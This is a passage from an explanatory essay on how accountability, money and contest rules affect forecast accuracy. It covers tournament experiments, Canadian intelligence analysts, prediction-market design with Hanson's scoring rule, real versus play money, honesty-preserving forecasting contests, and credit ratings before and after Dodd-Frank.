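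Seeing accuracy scores could account for part of the result. Everyone in the main experiment learned how their questions turned out, but process forecasters did not get their Brier scores until the season ended. The outcome and hybrid groups, which did best, saw theirs throughout. In the laboratory studies of feedback described earlier, people often learned more from a summary of their performance than from outcomes alone. The tournament therefore tested a package of an instruction, a regular accuracy score and a ranking. An office that introduced outcome accountability would probably adopt the whole package, so the comparison is still useful, but it does not separate the effect of having to answer for the score from the effect of seeing it.

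Other research suggests that the result depends on the task. *The effect of outcome vs process accountability focus on performance* (2022), a meta-analysis, found an average advantage of 0.48 for outcome accountability on complex tasks and 0.96 for process accountability on simpler ones. Forecasting world politics is a complex task. When a checklist reliably leads to the right answer, as in much routine work, people gain less from looking for their own methods.

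### Explanations that other people could use

Process accountability spread knowledge better. Raters changed their own forecast 10.6 percent of the time after reading an explanation from the process group, compared with 9.9 percent for the hybrid group and 8.2 percent for the outcome group. Across all groups, 85 percent of these changes made the forecast more accurate.

In an example from the *Appendix*, forecasters estimated the chance that anyone would officially announce a no-fly zone over part of Syria by a certain date. One forecaster said 15 percent and explained the military, financial and political obstacles. A rater who had said 30 percent read the explanation, marked it 4 out of 5 and lowered her forecast to 15 percent. Nobody announced a no-fly zone, so her Brier score improved from 0.18 to 0.045 on the 0-to-2 scale.

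The process group's advantage came from persuading readers more often. Readers who changed their forecasts gained about as much from an outcome forecaster's explanation as from a process forecaster's. Raters also gave the process group's explanations higher marks, mostly because they were longer and used more ideas from the course. Half the group's score depended on raters finding its explanations useful, so it had a direct reason to write persuasively. An organisation whose analysts mainly inform one another might still prefer process accountability, or the hybrid arrangement, which kept most of the benefit with little loss of accuracy.

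### The larger gap is harder to interpret

In the table, forecasters accountable for outcomes scored 0.282, while those without any accountability scored 0.411. This gap is more than twice the one between the outcome and process groups, and Chang and colleagues take it as evidence that accountability improves forecasting. But the unaccountable forecasters also received no feedback on their reasoning or results. They could learn from the newspaper whether Russia had annexed more territory, but nobody told them their scores or reminded them what they had predicted. Someone who never sees a score also has little reason to update an old forecast, and daily scoring penalises outdated forecasts.

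The paper's account of this comparison is inconsistent as well. The researchers recruited these forecasters separately, through press coverage of the tournament, and put them on a different platform. In one passage they write that they randomly assigned the recruits to outcome accountability or to none. Later they write that the assignment to the unaccountable group was not random and that the subjects were "not well matched". They also state that the unaccountable forecasters received no training, but the caption to their table of scores implies that they did.

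Training probably does not explain the gap. In the main experiment, outcome-accountable forecasters who had not taken the training course scored 0.269, about the same as those who had. Differences between the recruits in the two experiments may not matter much either, since the two outcome groups scored almost identically, at 0.277 and 0.282. Neither comparison rules out an effect of feedback, because the unaccountable group received none. The gap may be due to accountability, feedback or both, and if assignment was not random, also to differences between the people.

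For the same reason, the paper's estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did should be treated with caution. The researchers combined the gap in the main experiment with the larger gap from the separate comparison, so the problems with that comparison also affect the estimate. In a cleaner test, researchers would randomly assign people to two groups, give both the same questions, training and Brier scores, and tell only one group that its members would have to answer for their results. The main experiment's comparison between outcome and process accountability is much more reliable, because the researchers assigned people at random and everyone learned the outcomes.

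### Canadian analysts who had to answer for their forecasts

Intelligence analysts risk their reputations at work, while tournament forecasters risk little more than a poor ranking. Until recently, though, hardly anyone had scored the analysts' forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined reports that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa wrote for the Canadian government between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts attached numbers to their predictions, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened.

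The 1,514 forecasts in the main analysis had a mean Brier score of 0.074 on the single scale, or 0.148 on the scale the tournament used. With the decomposition used earlier for rain forecasts, the score breaks down as

0.240 (variance of the outcomes) + 0.016 (calibration error) − 0.182 (resolution) = 0.074.

The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. They were too cautious, so events they gave a 75 percent chance happened about 90 percent of the time. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. Mandel and Barnes easily corrected much of this by moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the analysts' own scale, which cut the typical gap between stated probability and observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

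Mandel and Barnes had to leave out many predictions. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague to be clearly judged right or wrong, and roughly 16 percent of all unconditional forecasts had no number. The score rose to 0.090 when they gave the vague outcomes partial credit, and to 0.097 when they set every missing number at 50 percent, so the exclusions do not explain the good result. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), they translated verbal forecasts such as "likely" into numbers and again found good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence.

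Tetlock had found much worse forecasting in an earlier study of political experts, who were overconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability may explain the difference. Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse their answers anonymously, whereas the Canadian analysts had to defend theirs to managers and sceptical readers in government. But nobody routinely told the analysts how accurate they had been, and the numbers did not appear in the finished reports. Their day-to-day accountability was therefore closer to process accountability, though they expected blame if an important forecast went wrong. Managers and often colleagues also reviewed each forecast, so the benefit could have come from pooling several people's knowledge.

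Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the two studies were hard to compare. They agreed that accountability had probably helped the Canadians, but noted that 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, while many in the earlier study looked five years ahead or more. More than half the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. The coders had classed 55 percent as "harder", but only after the events, when it is hard to remember how uncertain things had seemed. The best teams in the IARPA tournament had achieved similar Brier scores over similar periods.

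The Canadian figures are even harder to interpret because analysts sometimes predicted that an event would happen and sometimes that it would not. An analyst might assess a hundred unlikely wars, none of which breaks out. If the analyst gives 10 percent to "there will be war" for fifty of them and 90 percent to "there will be no war" for the other fifty, half the statements come true. The variance in outcomes is then at its maximum of 0.25, and the analyst appears to discriminate perfectly while knowing only that wars are rare. Mandel and Barnes report that their analysts' forecasts accounted for 76 percent of the variance in outcomes, against about 20 percent for the best of Tetlock's experts, but some of that difference could come from phrasing.

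The Canadian study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that accountability made the analysts accurate. It does provide evidence about conditions that no tournament reproduces, since the analysts forecast for a living over several years and expected real trouble if they were wrong. They seldom stayed near 50 percent, even though nobody could have accused them of a definite mistake there. They were cautious in a milder way, giving 75 percent where 90 would have been right.

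## Does money at stake improve estimates? Laboratory payments and prediction markets

Money is easier for researchers to measure and vary than the value a forecaster places on a good ranking or reputation. An experimenter can offer one group nothing for an accurate answer, another a dollar and a third a hundred dollars. Economists have generally expected better-paid subjects to work harder and do better. Psychologists have been more doubtful, because most volunteers already try to do well and effort doesn't help someone who doesn't know how to solve the problem.

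### Paying individuals for accuracy

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments in which subjects earned nothing, a little or a lot depending on their performance. Payment most often made no difference to average performance, but it frequently made the answers less scattered. Camerer and Hogarth chose many of the studies because they already knew them, and they counted results without pooling the data, so they could have missed a small effect spread over many experiments.

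Payment helped most where attention and persistence improve the answer. In an experiment by Libby and Lipe, subjects studied 28 internal controls that an accountant might look for in an audit. Some received a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered and could win a $5 bonus. The second group worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for the first. When subjects only had to recognise the items on a list, the extra work made little difference, and the second group scored 16.3, compared with 15.8 for the first.

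Payment made predictions worse in some tasks. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen showed subjects the grades of 20 students and asked which of them had won honours. They also gave subjects a simple formula that was right 70 percent of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid subjects mostly used the formula and got 66 percent right. Subjects who earned 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63 percent right. The difference is small, but it matters for forecasting, where a base rate or computer model is often a good starting point and a highly motivated person may be too eager to improve on it.

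In an experiment by Wright and Aboull-Ezz, students estimated the distribution of test scores, ages and starting salaries among recent business graduates. Students paid under a proper scoring rule had an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.07 for unpaid students. However, the experimenters told only the paid group about the scoring rule, and the rule itself may have helped those students understand what a good probability is. Camerer and Hogarth point out that a proper test would need one group with the rule but no money and another with money but no rule.

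Across the 74 experiments, paying participants a small amount instead of nothing changed their behaviour more often than multiplying an existing payment did. Smith and Walker estimated that one session of experience in a laboratory auction moved bids towards the theoretical prediction about as much as a tenfold increase in the stakes did.

Few of those experiments offered sums that were large relative to participants' incomes. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports one that did, with 1,236 college students in Nairobi. Each student first answered questions on one type of problem without payment, then on a different type for a maximum bonus randomly set at either $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

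One of the problems asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer if her screening test is positive. One percent of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80 percent of those who have it and 9.6 percent of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 80 will have cancer and a positive result, and about 950 will have a positive result without cancer, so the chance of cancer after a positive result is 7.8 percent. Most people give a much higher number because they neglect how rare the disease is. Students won the bonus if they came within two percentage points of the right answer.

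The $130 bonus made students spend about 40 percent longer on the problems but barely improved their answers. In five of the six tasks, there was no statistically reliable difference in errors between the small bonus and the large one. Even with a month's income at stake, error rates ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The exception was the sixth task, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, where a second look can be enough to correct it. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 people with training in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25 percent with the small bonus and by another 25 percent with the large one.

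The Nairobi experiment shows that paying people cannot quickly make up for a skill they lack, but these students had a single session and little opportunity to learn. Someone who expects to earn money from forecasts for years might take a course in probability, and Camerer and Hogarth think incentives matter for acquiring skills over such periods.

Payment can also distort reports when people misunderstand how it works. Enke and colleagues chose an all-or-nothing bonus over a more complex scoring rule partly because Danz and colleagues had found in 2019 that subjects seem to understand simpler rules better. In 2022, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson reported that explaining a payment based on a proper scoring rule could make reports less truthful. Part of the reason may be that the expected payment varies so little near the best answer. If an experimenter pays 10 dollars minus 10 times the Brier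 score, someone who believes 0.7 expects $7.90 for reporting 0.7 but can get $7.50 for certain by reporting 0.5. A subject who studies the payment table may give up the extra 40 cents for certainty, a trade that someone who knows only that honesty pays best has no reason to consider.

### How a market turns error into loss

In a prediction market, people choose how much to stake, and they bet against a price that reflects other people's opinions. Suppose a contract pays $100 if an event happens and currently costs $60. A trader who thinks the event has a 75 percent chance can buy the contract, and she will gain $40 if the event happens and lose $60 if it doesn't. A trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade and loses nothing, even if the price is badly wrong. A market therefore penalises people for disagreeing with the price in the wrong direction, whereas a scoring rule penalises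 every forecast for its distance from the outcome.

Many prediction markets use an order book, which lists the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. A trade happens when a buyer and a seller agree on a price, and observers read the latest price as a probability. Apart from fees, every dollar one trader wins comes from another. This works well when there are many traders, but when there are few, someone with useful information may find nobody to trade with, and the last price can be out of date.

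The economist Robin Hanson proposed a solution in 2003, the logarithmic market scoring rule, in which a program is always ready to trade. The rule builds on the log score. The market has a current probability p, and anyone may replace it with a new probability p′. The person who does so receives b times the log score of the new probability and pays b times the log score of the old one. Her net payment is

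b × ln(p′/p) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it does not.

The trader can't change the score of the old probability, and the log score is strictly proper, so her expected profit is highest when she moves the market probability to exactly the one she believes. She loses money if her probability turns out to score worse than the one she replaced.

In practice, traders buy contracts and never see the logarithms. Let y be the number of "yes" contracts that the program has sold and n the number of "no" contracts, each of which pays one dollar if it proves right. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give the formula for the price of a "yes" contract, which in dollars is

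p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

Dividing p by 1 − p gives e^((y − n)/b). To raise the price from p to p′, a trader must therefore buy

b × [ln(p′/(1 − p′)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] contracts.

The price climbs as she buys, and her payments add up to b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). If the event does not happen, she loses that amount. If it does happen, she receives a dollar for each contract, for a net gain of b × ln(p′/p). Buying contracts from the program therefore gives her exactly the same payoffs as the exchange of log scores.

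Suppose that the price is 0.5 and a trader moves it to 0.8. She buys b × ln 4, or 1.39b, contracts and pays 0.92b for them. If the event happens, she gains 1.39b − 0.92b = 0.47b, and otherwise she loses 0.92b. If the true probability is 0.8, her average gain is

0.8 × 0.47b − 0.2 × 0.92b = 0.19b.

With b set at $100, she wins $47 or loses $92, for an average gain of $19. She would gain an average of $17 if she stopped at 0.7 and $15 if she moved the price to 0.9. If the true probability is only 0.6, moving the price to 0.8 costs her an average of $8, because the price she replaced was closer to 0.6.

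The number b sets the market's depth, which is how much money it takes to move the price. The Good Judgment Project, a research team in the IARPA forecasting tournament, ran its own markets there with b set at 250. Contracts paid 100 play dollars, and each trader started with 10,000. Buying 100 contracts raised the price from $50 to $59.87 and cost about $5,500, more than half of the starting balance. A newcomer who spent the whole balance on one question could have raised its price from $50 to only about $66.

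A deeper market, which has a larger b, can cost its sponsor more. When several traders move the price in turn, each pays the score of the previous trader's probability and receives the score of their own, so the intermediate scores cancel out. If the market opens at 0.5, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, or about 0.69b, however many people trade. Because the sponsor covers this loss, the market can reward informed traders even if nobody else makes a mistake, unlike an order book.

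Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs in the tournament's third season by randomly assigning several hundred people to each. Over 147 questions, the mean Brier score on the doubled scale was 0.211 for Hanson's rule and 0.245 for the order book. The order book did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened. This is consistent with Hanson's argument, though the researchers did not randomly vary how many people traded on each question. Both markets paid in the same play money, so the difference came from the trading rule.

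### Real money against play money

If financial risk makes prices accurate, people who trade for real money should produce better forecasts than people who trade for points. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared two websites during the 2003 American football season. TradeSports customers bet their own money, while NewsFutures users received play money, and those with the most of it could bid for a few prizes each month. For each of 208 games, the researchers recorded the last trade on each site before noon on game day.

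Neither site was clearly more accurate. The average gap between price and outcome was 0.439 on the real-money site and 0.436 on the play-money site, and the average log score was −0.631 on both. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human participants. After 14 weeks, the play-money prices ranked 11th and the real-money prices 12th.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons unrelated to forecasting, such as an inheritance. A play-money trader can become rich only by trading well. The benefit of searching for information may have been hard to detect in football because newspapers and television already covered every team in detail and large betting markets had published odds. Play-money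 traders could therefore use research that other people had done for money.

The comparison also had little power to detect a modest difference, because the prices on the two sites differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. When the researchers used both prices to predict the winners, each received about half the weight, but the standard errors were larger than the weights. The result therefore rules out a large advantage for real money in football, but not a small one.

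In *Statistical tests of real-money versus play-money prediction markets*, Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets for events other than sports. This fits the idea that money matters more when traders have to find the information themselves, but people who trade on politics for real money may also differ from those who trade for fun.

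In *Real-money vs. play-money forecasting accuracy in online prediction markets*, Diemer and Poblete Lavanchy (2010) analysed 44,169 trading observations from iPredict, which offered both kinds of contract, and so avoided some of the differences between websites. Play-money contracts looked slightly more accurate when all events were pooled, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Real-money contracts were significantly more accurate in a comparison of contracts on the same events. This second comparison deserves more weight because an average over different events depends partly on how many easy questions each kind of contract happened to cover.

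*Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reaches a different conclusion, but without matched questions. It compares Hypermind, a play-money market, with the two largest real-money markets. Servan-Schreiber founded Hypermind and ran NewsFutures at the time of the football study, so he has had a commercial interest in both comparisons. His data cover 1,141 markets over 12 years. Hypermind gives all traders the same amount of play money and does not replace what they lose. The best traders share cash prizes, which have totalled 72,000 euros, or about 63 euros per market.

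On the same scale, Hypermind had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.165 for 259 Polymarket questions and 0.199 for 183 Kalshi questions. Polymarket and Kalshi traders, who bet real money, had bet on more sports events, where their scores were worst. Servan-Schreiber adjusted for the mix of topics, which lowered the scores to 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. All three platforms were well calibrated, with average errors of two percentage points or less.

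Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the three are in the same range, because they listed very few identical questions and operated in different years. Even that conclusion depends on the questions being about equally hard within each topic. An election with a clear favourite and one that is almost tied both count as politics, so adjusting for topic cannot correct for that difference. Good calibration does not resolve the comparison either, because 88 percent of the Kalshi markets in his calibration data were priced between 45 and 50 percent, and most of those were short-term contracts designed to be close to a coin toss. The Hypermind data show that a market can produce useful probabilities when its traders risk none of their own money. But they are weak evidence that real money would add nothing, and the matched contracts on iPredict suggest that it can help.

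### Asking people for probabilities instead

A prediction market gives people a reason to be accurate and combines their opinions into one number. To find out how much the trading itself contributes, researchers can compare the market with a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities that are then combined statistically. Many economists would expect the market to be more accurate. Philip Tetlock says in Penn Almanac's *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets* that, in theory, markets should "always win" because they are the most efficient way to combine what a crowd knows.

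*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared a prediction market with polls, using forecasts from more than 2,400 people on 261 events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. The researchers randomly assigned participants to an order-book market, which ranked them by earnings, or to a poll, which ranked them by Brier score. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, then recalibrated the average. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions.

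The experiment compared whole systems, because different people took part in the polls and the markets, and only some of them could talk to teammates. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) obtained both kinds of estimate from the same people by having 535 traders state a probability from 0 to 100 before every order they placed in the tournament's market. They then compared the market price with the stated probabilities over 113 questions. Scores are on the doubled scale.

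| Estimate | Mean Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Simple average of all stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Most recent 20 percent only | 0.249 |
| Recent probabilities, weighted by track record | 0.217 |
| Recent, weighted and moved away from 50 percent | 0.210 |
| Average of the market price and the 0.210 estimate | 0.210 |

The researchers moved the average away from 0.5 because errors tend to pull individual probabilities towards 0.5, and because each person lacks some of the information others have. They replaced an average of p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which turns 0.70 into 0.84. They had chosen this formula and the weights using earlier data, so they did not tailor the method to these questions.

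The difference in accuracy between the market price and the best combination of stated probabilities could have been due to chance. But averaging the two was more accurate than the price alone on 85 percent of the questions, and by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. People's stated probabilities therefore contained information that their trades had not brought into the price, even though they earned nothing for accuracy. The probabilities were most useful when a question was months from its resolution or when buyers' and sellers' prices were far apart. Shortly before resolution, in an active market, the price was better.

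The traders in Dana and colleagues' study could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so the study did not show that a poll can work without a market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* provides better evidence on this because its poll forecasters did not trade.

In the tournament's fourth season, the market used Hanson's rule, and the polls lost most of their advantage. Atanasov and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.215 for about 400 ordinary forecasters in a market and 0.203 for a similar number in team polls. Small groups of elite forecasters, who had finished in the top 2 percent in an earlier season, scored 0.173 in a market and 0.156 in a poll. The difference between markets and polls could have been due to chance, but the elite groups were reliably better, with scores about 21 percent lower. The choice of forecasters mattered more than whether they traded or stated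 probabilities, though past accuracy may not explain the whole gap, because elite forecasters also had other advantages, such as workshops with one another.

### The objection that nobody risked real money

All of these tournament markets used play money. Participants earned a $250 gift card for making enough forecasts or trades, so a trader who lost her entire play balance could receive the same card as the person at the top of the leaderboard. A defender of markets can object that the researchers removed the financial stake that was supposed to make markets work.

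Dana and colleagues reply that their traders competed for places on the leaderboard and in the elite group, and that markets without financial incentives have often done well elsewhere. This reply is reasonable for football but less convincing for world politics, given Rosenbloom and Notz's results. If real money made prices on political questions even slightly more accurate, it could close the gap between 0.227 and 0.210.

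Random assignment made the comparison fair by preventing the most interested people from choosing the market, but it also removed one way in which money might help. A real-money market may do well because it attracts people who have relevant information. A shipping clerk who has seen an unusual order for military equipment might open an account and bet heavily on a war. An experiment that recruits its participants in advance and gives each the same balance would not attract her.

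More money does not always attract better-informed people, though. Dana and colleagues cite research on real-money markets in which heavier trading drew in naive participants and moved prices further from what the evidence supported. They also report that Goel and others studied thousands of American football games and found betting markets only slightly more accurate than opinion polls. As in the earlier football study, the comparison is limited because fans who answer a poll may have seen the betting odds.

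The objection therefore limits the conclusion, since these experiments do not show that a well-designed poll would beat a busy real-money market on political questions. But it does not support the broader belief that a stated probability is worthless unless the person has bet money on it. The poll forecasters had no money at stake either, and they still matched or beat the traders.

### What money adds when it helps

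The laboratory studies give little reason to think that a financial stake much improves each person's judgment. Money can still improve the combined estimate by changing how much each person's opinion counts. For example, suppose two traders, Ana and Ben, each start with $1,000 and face a series of similar questions on which the event happens 80 percent of the time. Ana always estimates the probability at 0.8, and Ben always estimates it at 0.4. On each question, they divide all their money between "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to their estimates. On the first question, Ana puts $800 on "yes" and Ben puts $400, so $1,200 of the $2,000 is on "yes" and the price of a "yes" contract settles at 0.60.

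If the event happens, Ana ends up with $1,333 and Ben with $667. If it does not, she has $500 and he has $1,500. After ten questions, eight of which resolved as "yes", Ana has about $1,930 and Ben has about $70. The next price is 0.79, close to the true probability. The price improved because Ben lost most of his money and so had less influence on it, even though neither trader changed their beliefs.

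This process works with play money too, provided that people who run out cannot get more. It can work less well with real money if poor forecasters keep adding money from their salaries. In the market that Dana and colleagues studied, the ten most active of the 535 traders accounted for 44 percent of the contracts ordered. Traders' earnings had a correlation of 0.55 with the accuracy of their stated beliefs, so money did tend to reach the better forecasters.

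Wealth is a noisy measure of skill, however, because one large bet can determine how a trader finishes the season. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary traders' rankings had a correlation of only 0.20 from one season to the next, compared with 0.38 for poll forecasters ranked by Brier score. The two measures were about equally useful for identifying elite forecasters. People who qualified by earning the most in a market later did as well in polls as those who had qualified through a poll. An organisation that keeps good track records can therefore give better forecasters more influence without making anybody bet, as Dana and colleagues did when they weighted the stated probabilities.

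A more distinctive advantage of money is that it can pay for participation and research. The tournament's gift cards gave people a reason to keep forecasting, although they did not reward accuracy. A market can also pay traders to gather information. Suppose the market price puts the chance that the bridge will reopen on time at 0.5, and a trader could spend $50 to visit the site and learn enough to revise that chance to either 0.8 or 0.2. Under Hanson's rule, she expects to gain 0.19b from either finding, so the visit is worthwhile if b is more than about $260. With b at $260, the sponsor can lose at most about $180. With play money, she would have to pay for the trip herself, and her only reward would be a better place on the leaderboard.

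## Contests, credit ratings and the L'Aquila trial: consequences that distort estimates

Under Hanson's trading rule, a trader does best by moving the price to the probability she believes. Prizes, lawsuits and criminal trials can matter far more to an estimator than a market does, but many of them do not make honesty the best strategy. They may favour the most extreme forecaster, or punish errors in only one direction, as television viewers do when they forgive unexpected sunshine but not unexpected rain. The larger these consequences are, the more reason people have to give estimates they do not believe.

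### Contests with a single winner

When a contest offers one prize for the best Brier score on a single question, a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by exaggerating. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) describe two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. If both report honestly, the first has the better score only when the event does not happen, so she expects to win 20 percent of the time. If she reports 0.95 instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she expects 80 percent of the time, and her expected Brier score worsens by only about 0.02. Her rival can reason in the same way. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) analysed this game and found that forecasters who care about their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

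Adding questions to a contest helps expose forecasters who exaggerate, since they should do badly on many of them, but it helps less when the answers have a common cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a contest about coin flips. Before the contest starts, someone makes a fair draw in secret to decide whether every coin will land heads with probability 2/3 or every coin will land heads with probability 1/3. The contestants know how the draw works but not its result, and they must state all their probabilities before seeing any flips.

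An honest forecaster gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each flip. Two rivals gamble on the hidden draw, one always saying 2/3 and the other always 1/3. The table gives the expected log scores per flip.

| Report on every flip | If the draw favours heads | If the draw favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |

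The honest forecaster has the best average but comes second whichever way the draw goes. With h heads in 100 flips, the rival who says 2/3 has a total score of

h × ln(2/3) + (100 − h) × ln(1/3),

while the honest forecaster always has 100 × ln(1/2), or −69.3. The rival's total is higher from 59 heads upwards. By symmetry, the rival who says 1/3 wins with 41 heads or fewer, so the honest forecaster needs between 42 and 58. But the coins will land heads about 67 times or about 33 times, and a result in the middle is rare. The honest forecaster comes first only about 4 percent of the time. Scoring the contest with the Brier score would not help, because it picks the same winner for every possible number of heads.

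An election can serve as the hidden draw. Many questions asked in September 2024 about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidency. A careful forecaster would have averaged over both possible winners, but a contestant who wanted first place had a better chance of getting it by treating one of them as certain to win.

Some contestants have openly chosen their forecasts to win rather than to be accurate. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, whom Paleka and colleagues quote, said he had tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball forecasting contest run by Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modeled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

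An organiser who hires the winner of the coin contest also gets a worse forecaster. If someone then makes a new secret draw, the winner can expect to score −0.75 per flip, where the honest forecaster would have expected −0.69. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single cause decides the result. In the coin contest, the honest forecaster has the best total about half the time after two rounds of 100 flips, each with its own draw, and about 88 percent of the time after ten. Repeated testing is slow when the events are rare, since ten presidential elections take forty years.

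### Lotteries that make honesty pay

The simplest remedy is to pay all forecasters according to their scores. Organisers often prefer a single prize because it attracts attention and saves them from making many small payments. Netflix made headlines by offering a million dollars to the best entrant in its contest, which it would hardly have done by offering every entrant a few dollars.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot always be a forecaster's single best choice in a contest where the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. On one yes-or-no question, once her rivals have reported, her report can have only four results: she wins whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it doesn't, or never. She can choose from infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must have the same result, and the honest report can't always be better than every other.

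They therefore propose to award the prize by lottery. Each of n forecasters starts with an equal chance, which the organiser adjusts for accuracy:

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others).

The score can be 1 minus the Brier score, which keeps it between 0 and 1. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, and under a proper rule she does that by reporting what she believes. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 expects a 50.5 percent chance of the prize if she reports 0.8 and 49.4 percent if she reports 0.95. Her attitude to risk makes no difference, because she either gets the prize or doesn't, and everyone prefers a better chance of getting it.

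With several questions, the organiser averages each forecaster's chances of winning across them. In the coin contest, the honest forecaster would then win 34.3 percent of the time and each rival 32.9 percent. That is much better for her than 4 percent, but hardly different from drawing lots. The best of 100 entrants could never have more than a 2 percent chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues also show that, for two forecasters and one event, no contest that rewards honesty can pick the better forecaster more often than this one, subject to some technical conditions.

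A variant holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough unrelated questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But the proof requires forecasters to regard the questions as independent, and the coin flips are not. When the hidden draw favours heads, the gambler who always says 2/3 wins 35.6 percent of the separate lotteries and the honest forecaster wins 34.3 percent, so the gambler still beats the honest one in a long contest. Neither design can use the log score, because an organiser can't convert an unlimited loss into a chance of winning.

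Exaggeration may not matter to an organiser who only wants a good average. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. This is plausible, since the tournament researchers improved their averages by moving them away from 50 percent. But an organiser can make that correction herself and choose its size if the reports are honest, whereas if they are exaggerated she has to guess how much each contestant exaggerated.

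### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating grades a borrower's ability to repay on a letter scale from AAA (safest) to D (default). Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade. An agency that issues ratings for decades ought to have a strong reason to be accurate, because investors can compare its ratings with later defaults and ignore it if it misleads them.

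That reason became weaker from 1974, when the agencies began charging bond issuers for ratings instead of charging investors. They did so partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to copy reports without paying. An issuer wants a high rating and can look for an agency that will give it one. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two dominant agencies, got worse as a third agency, Fitch, took more of the market. With more competition, a reputation for accuracy brought in less future income.

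The agencies also faced little legal risk. They argued successfully that ratings were opinions, which the US First Amendment protects as free speech. An investor who sued had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy, and most suits never reached trial.

Credit ratings failed on securitized debt, which passes on the payments from a pool of loans such as home mortgages. Many highly rated securities of this kind defaulted in 2007 and 2008, and many observers partly blamed inflated ratings for the market's growth and collapse. Investors bore the losses directly, while the rating agencies had already earned their fees.

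### What greater liability did to ratings

In July 2010, Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act. The act let investors sue a rating agency by arguing that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to make a reasonable investigation. It also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, to penalise misstatements, and let the commission deny an agency official recognition for a class of securities if its ratings proved inaccurate.

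Another section of the act made agencies liable as experts for ratings that issuers quoted in their registration statements. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, since withholding an estimate is often the safest response to a new liability. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the Commission suspended the requirement to quote ratings for those securities.

The new penalties applied mainly to optimistic ratings. An investor who loses money when a highly rated company defaults may sue, but nobody is likely to sue because a poorly rated company survived. The economist Stephen Morris had modelled the likely result in 2001. In his example, a social scientist advises a policy maker on affirmative action and fears that opposing it will make her look racist. She therefore recommends it whatever she believes, and the policy maker, who understands her position, learns nothing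 from the advice. An agency that fears a reputation for optimism could similarly issue low ratings regardless of what its analysts know.

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, found this pattern among corporate bonds. They compared 18,606 rating announcements from January 2006 until the act passed with 8,019 from then until May 2012. For companies with similar finances, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the act. The odds of a false warning, defined as a speculative-grade rating with no default within a year, were 1.84 times as high.

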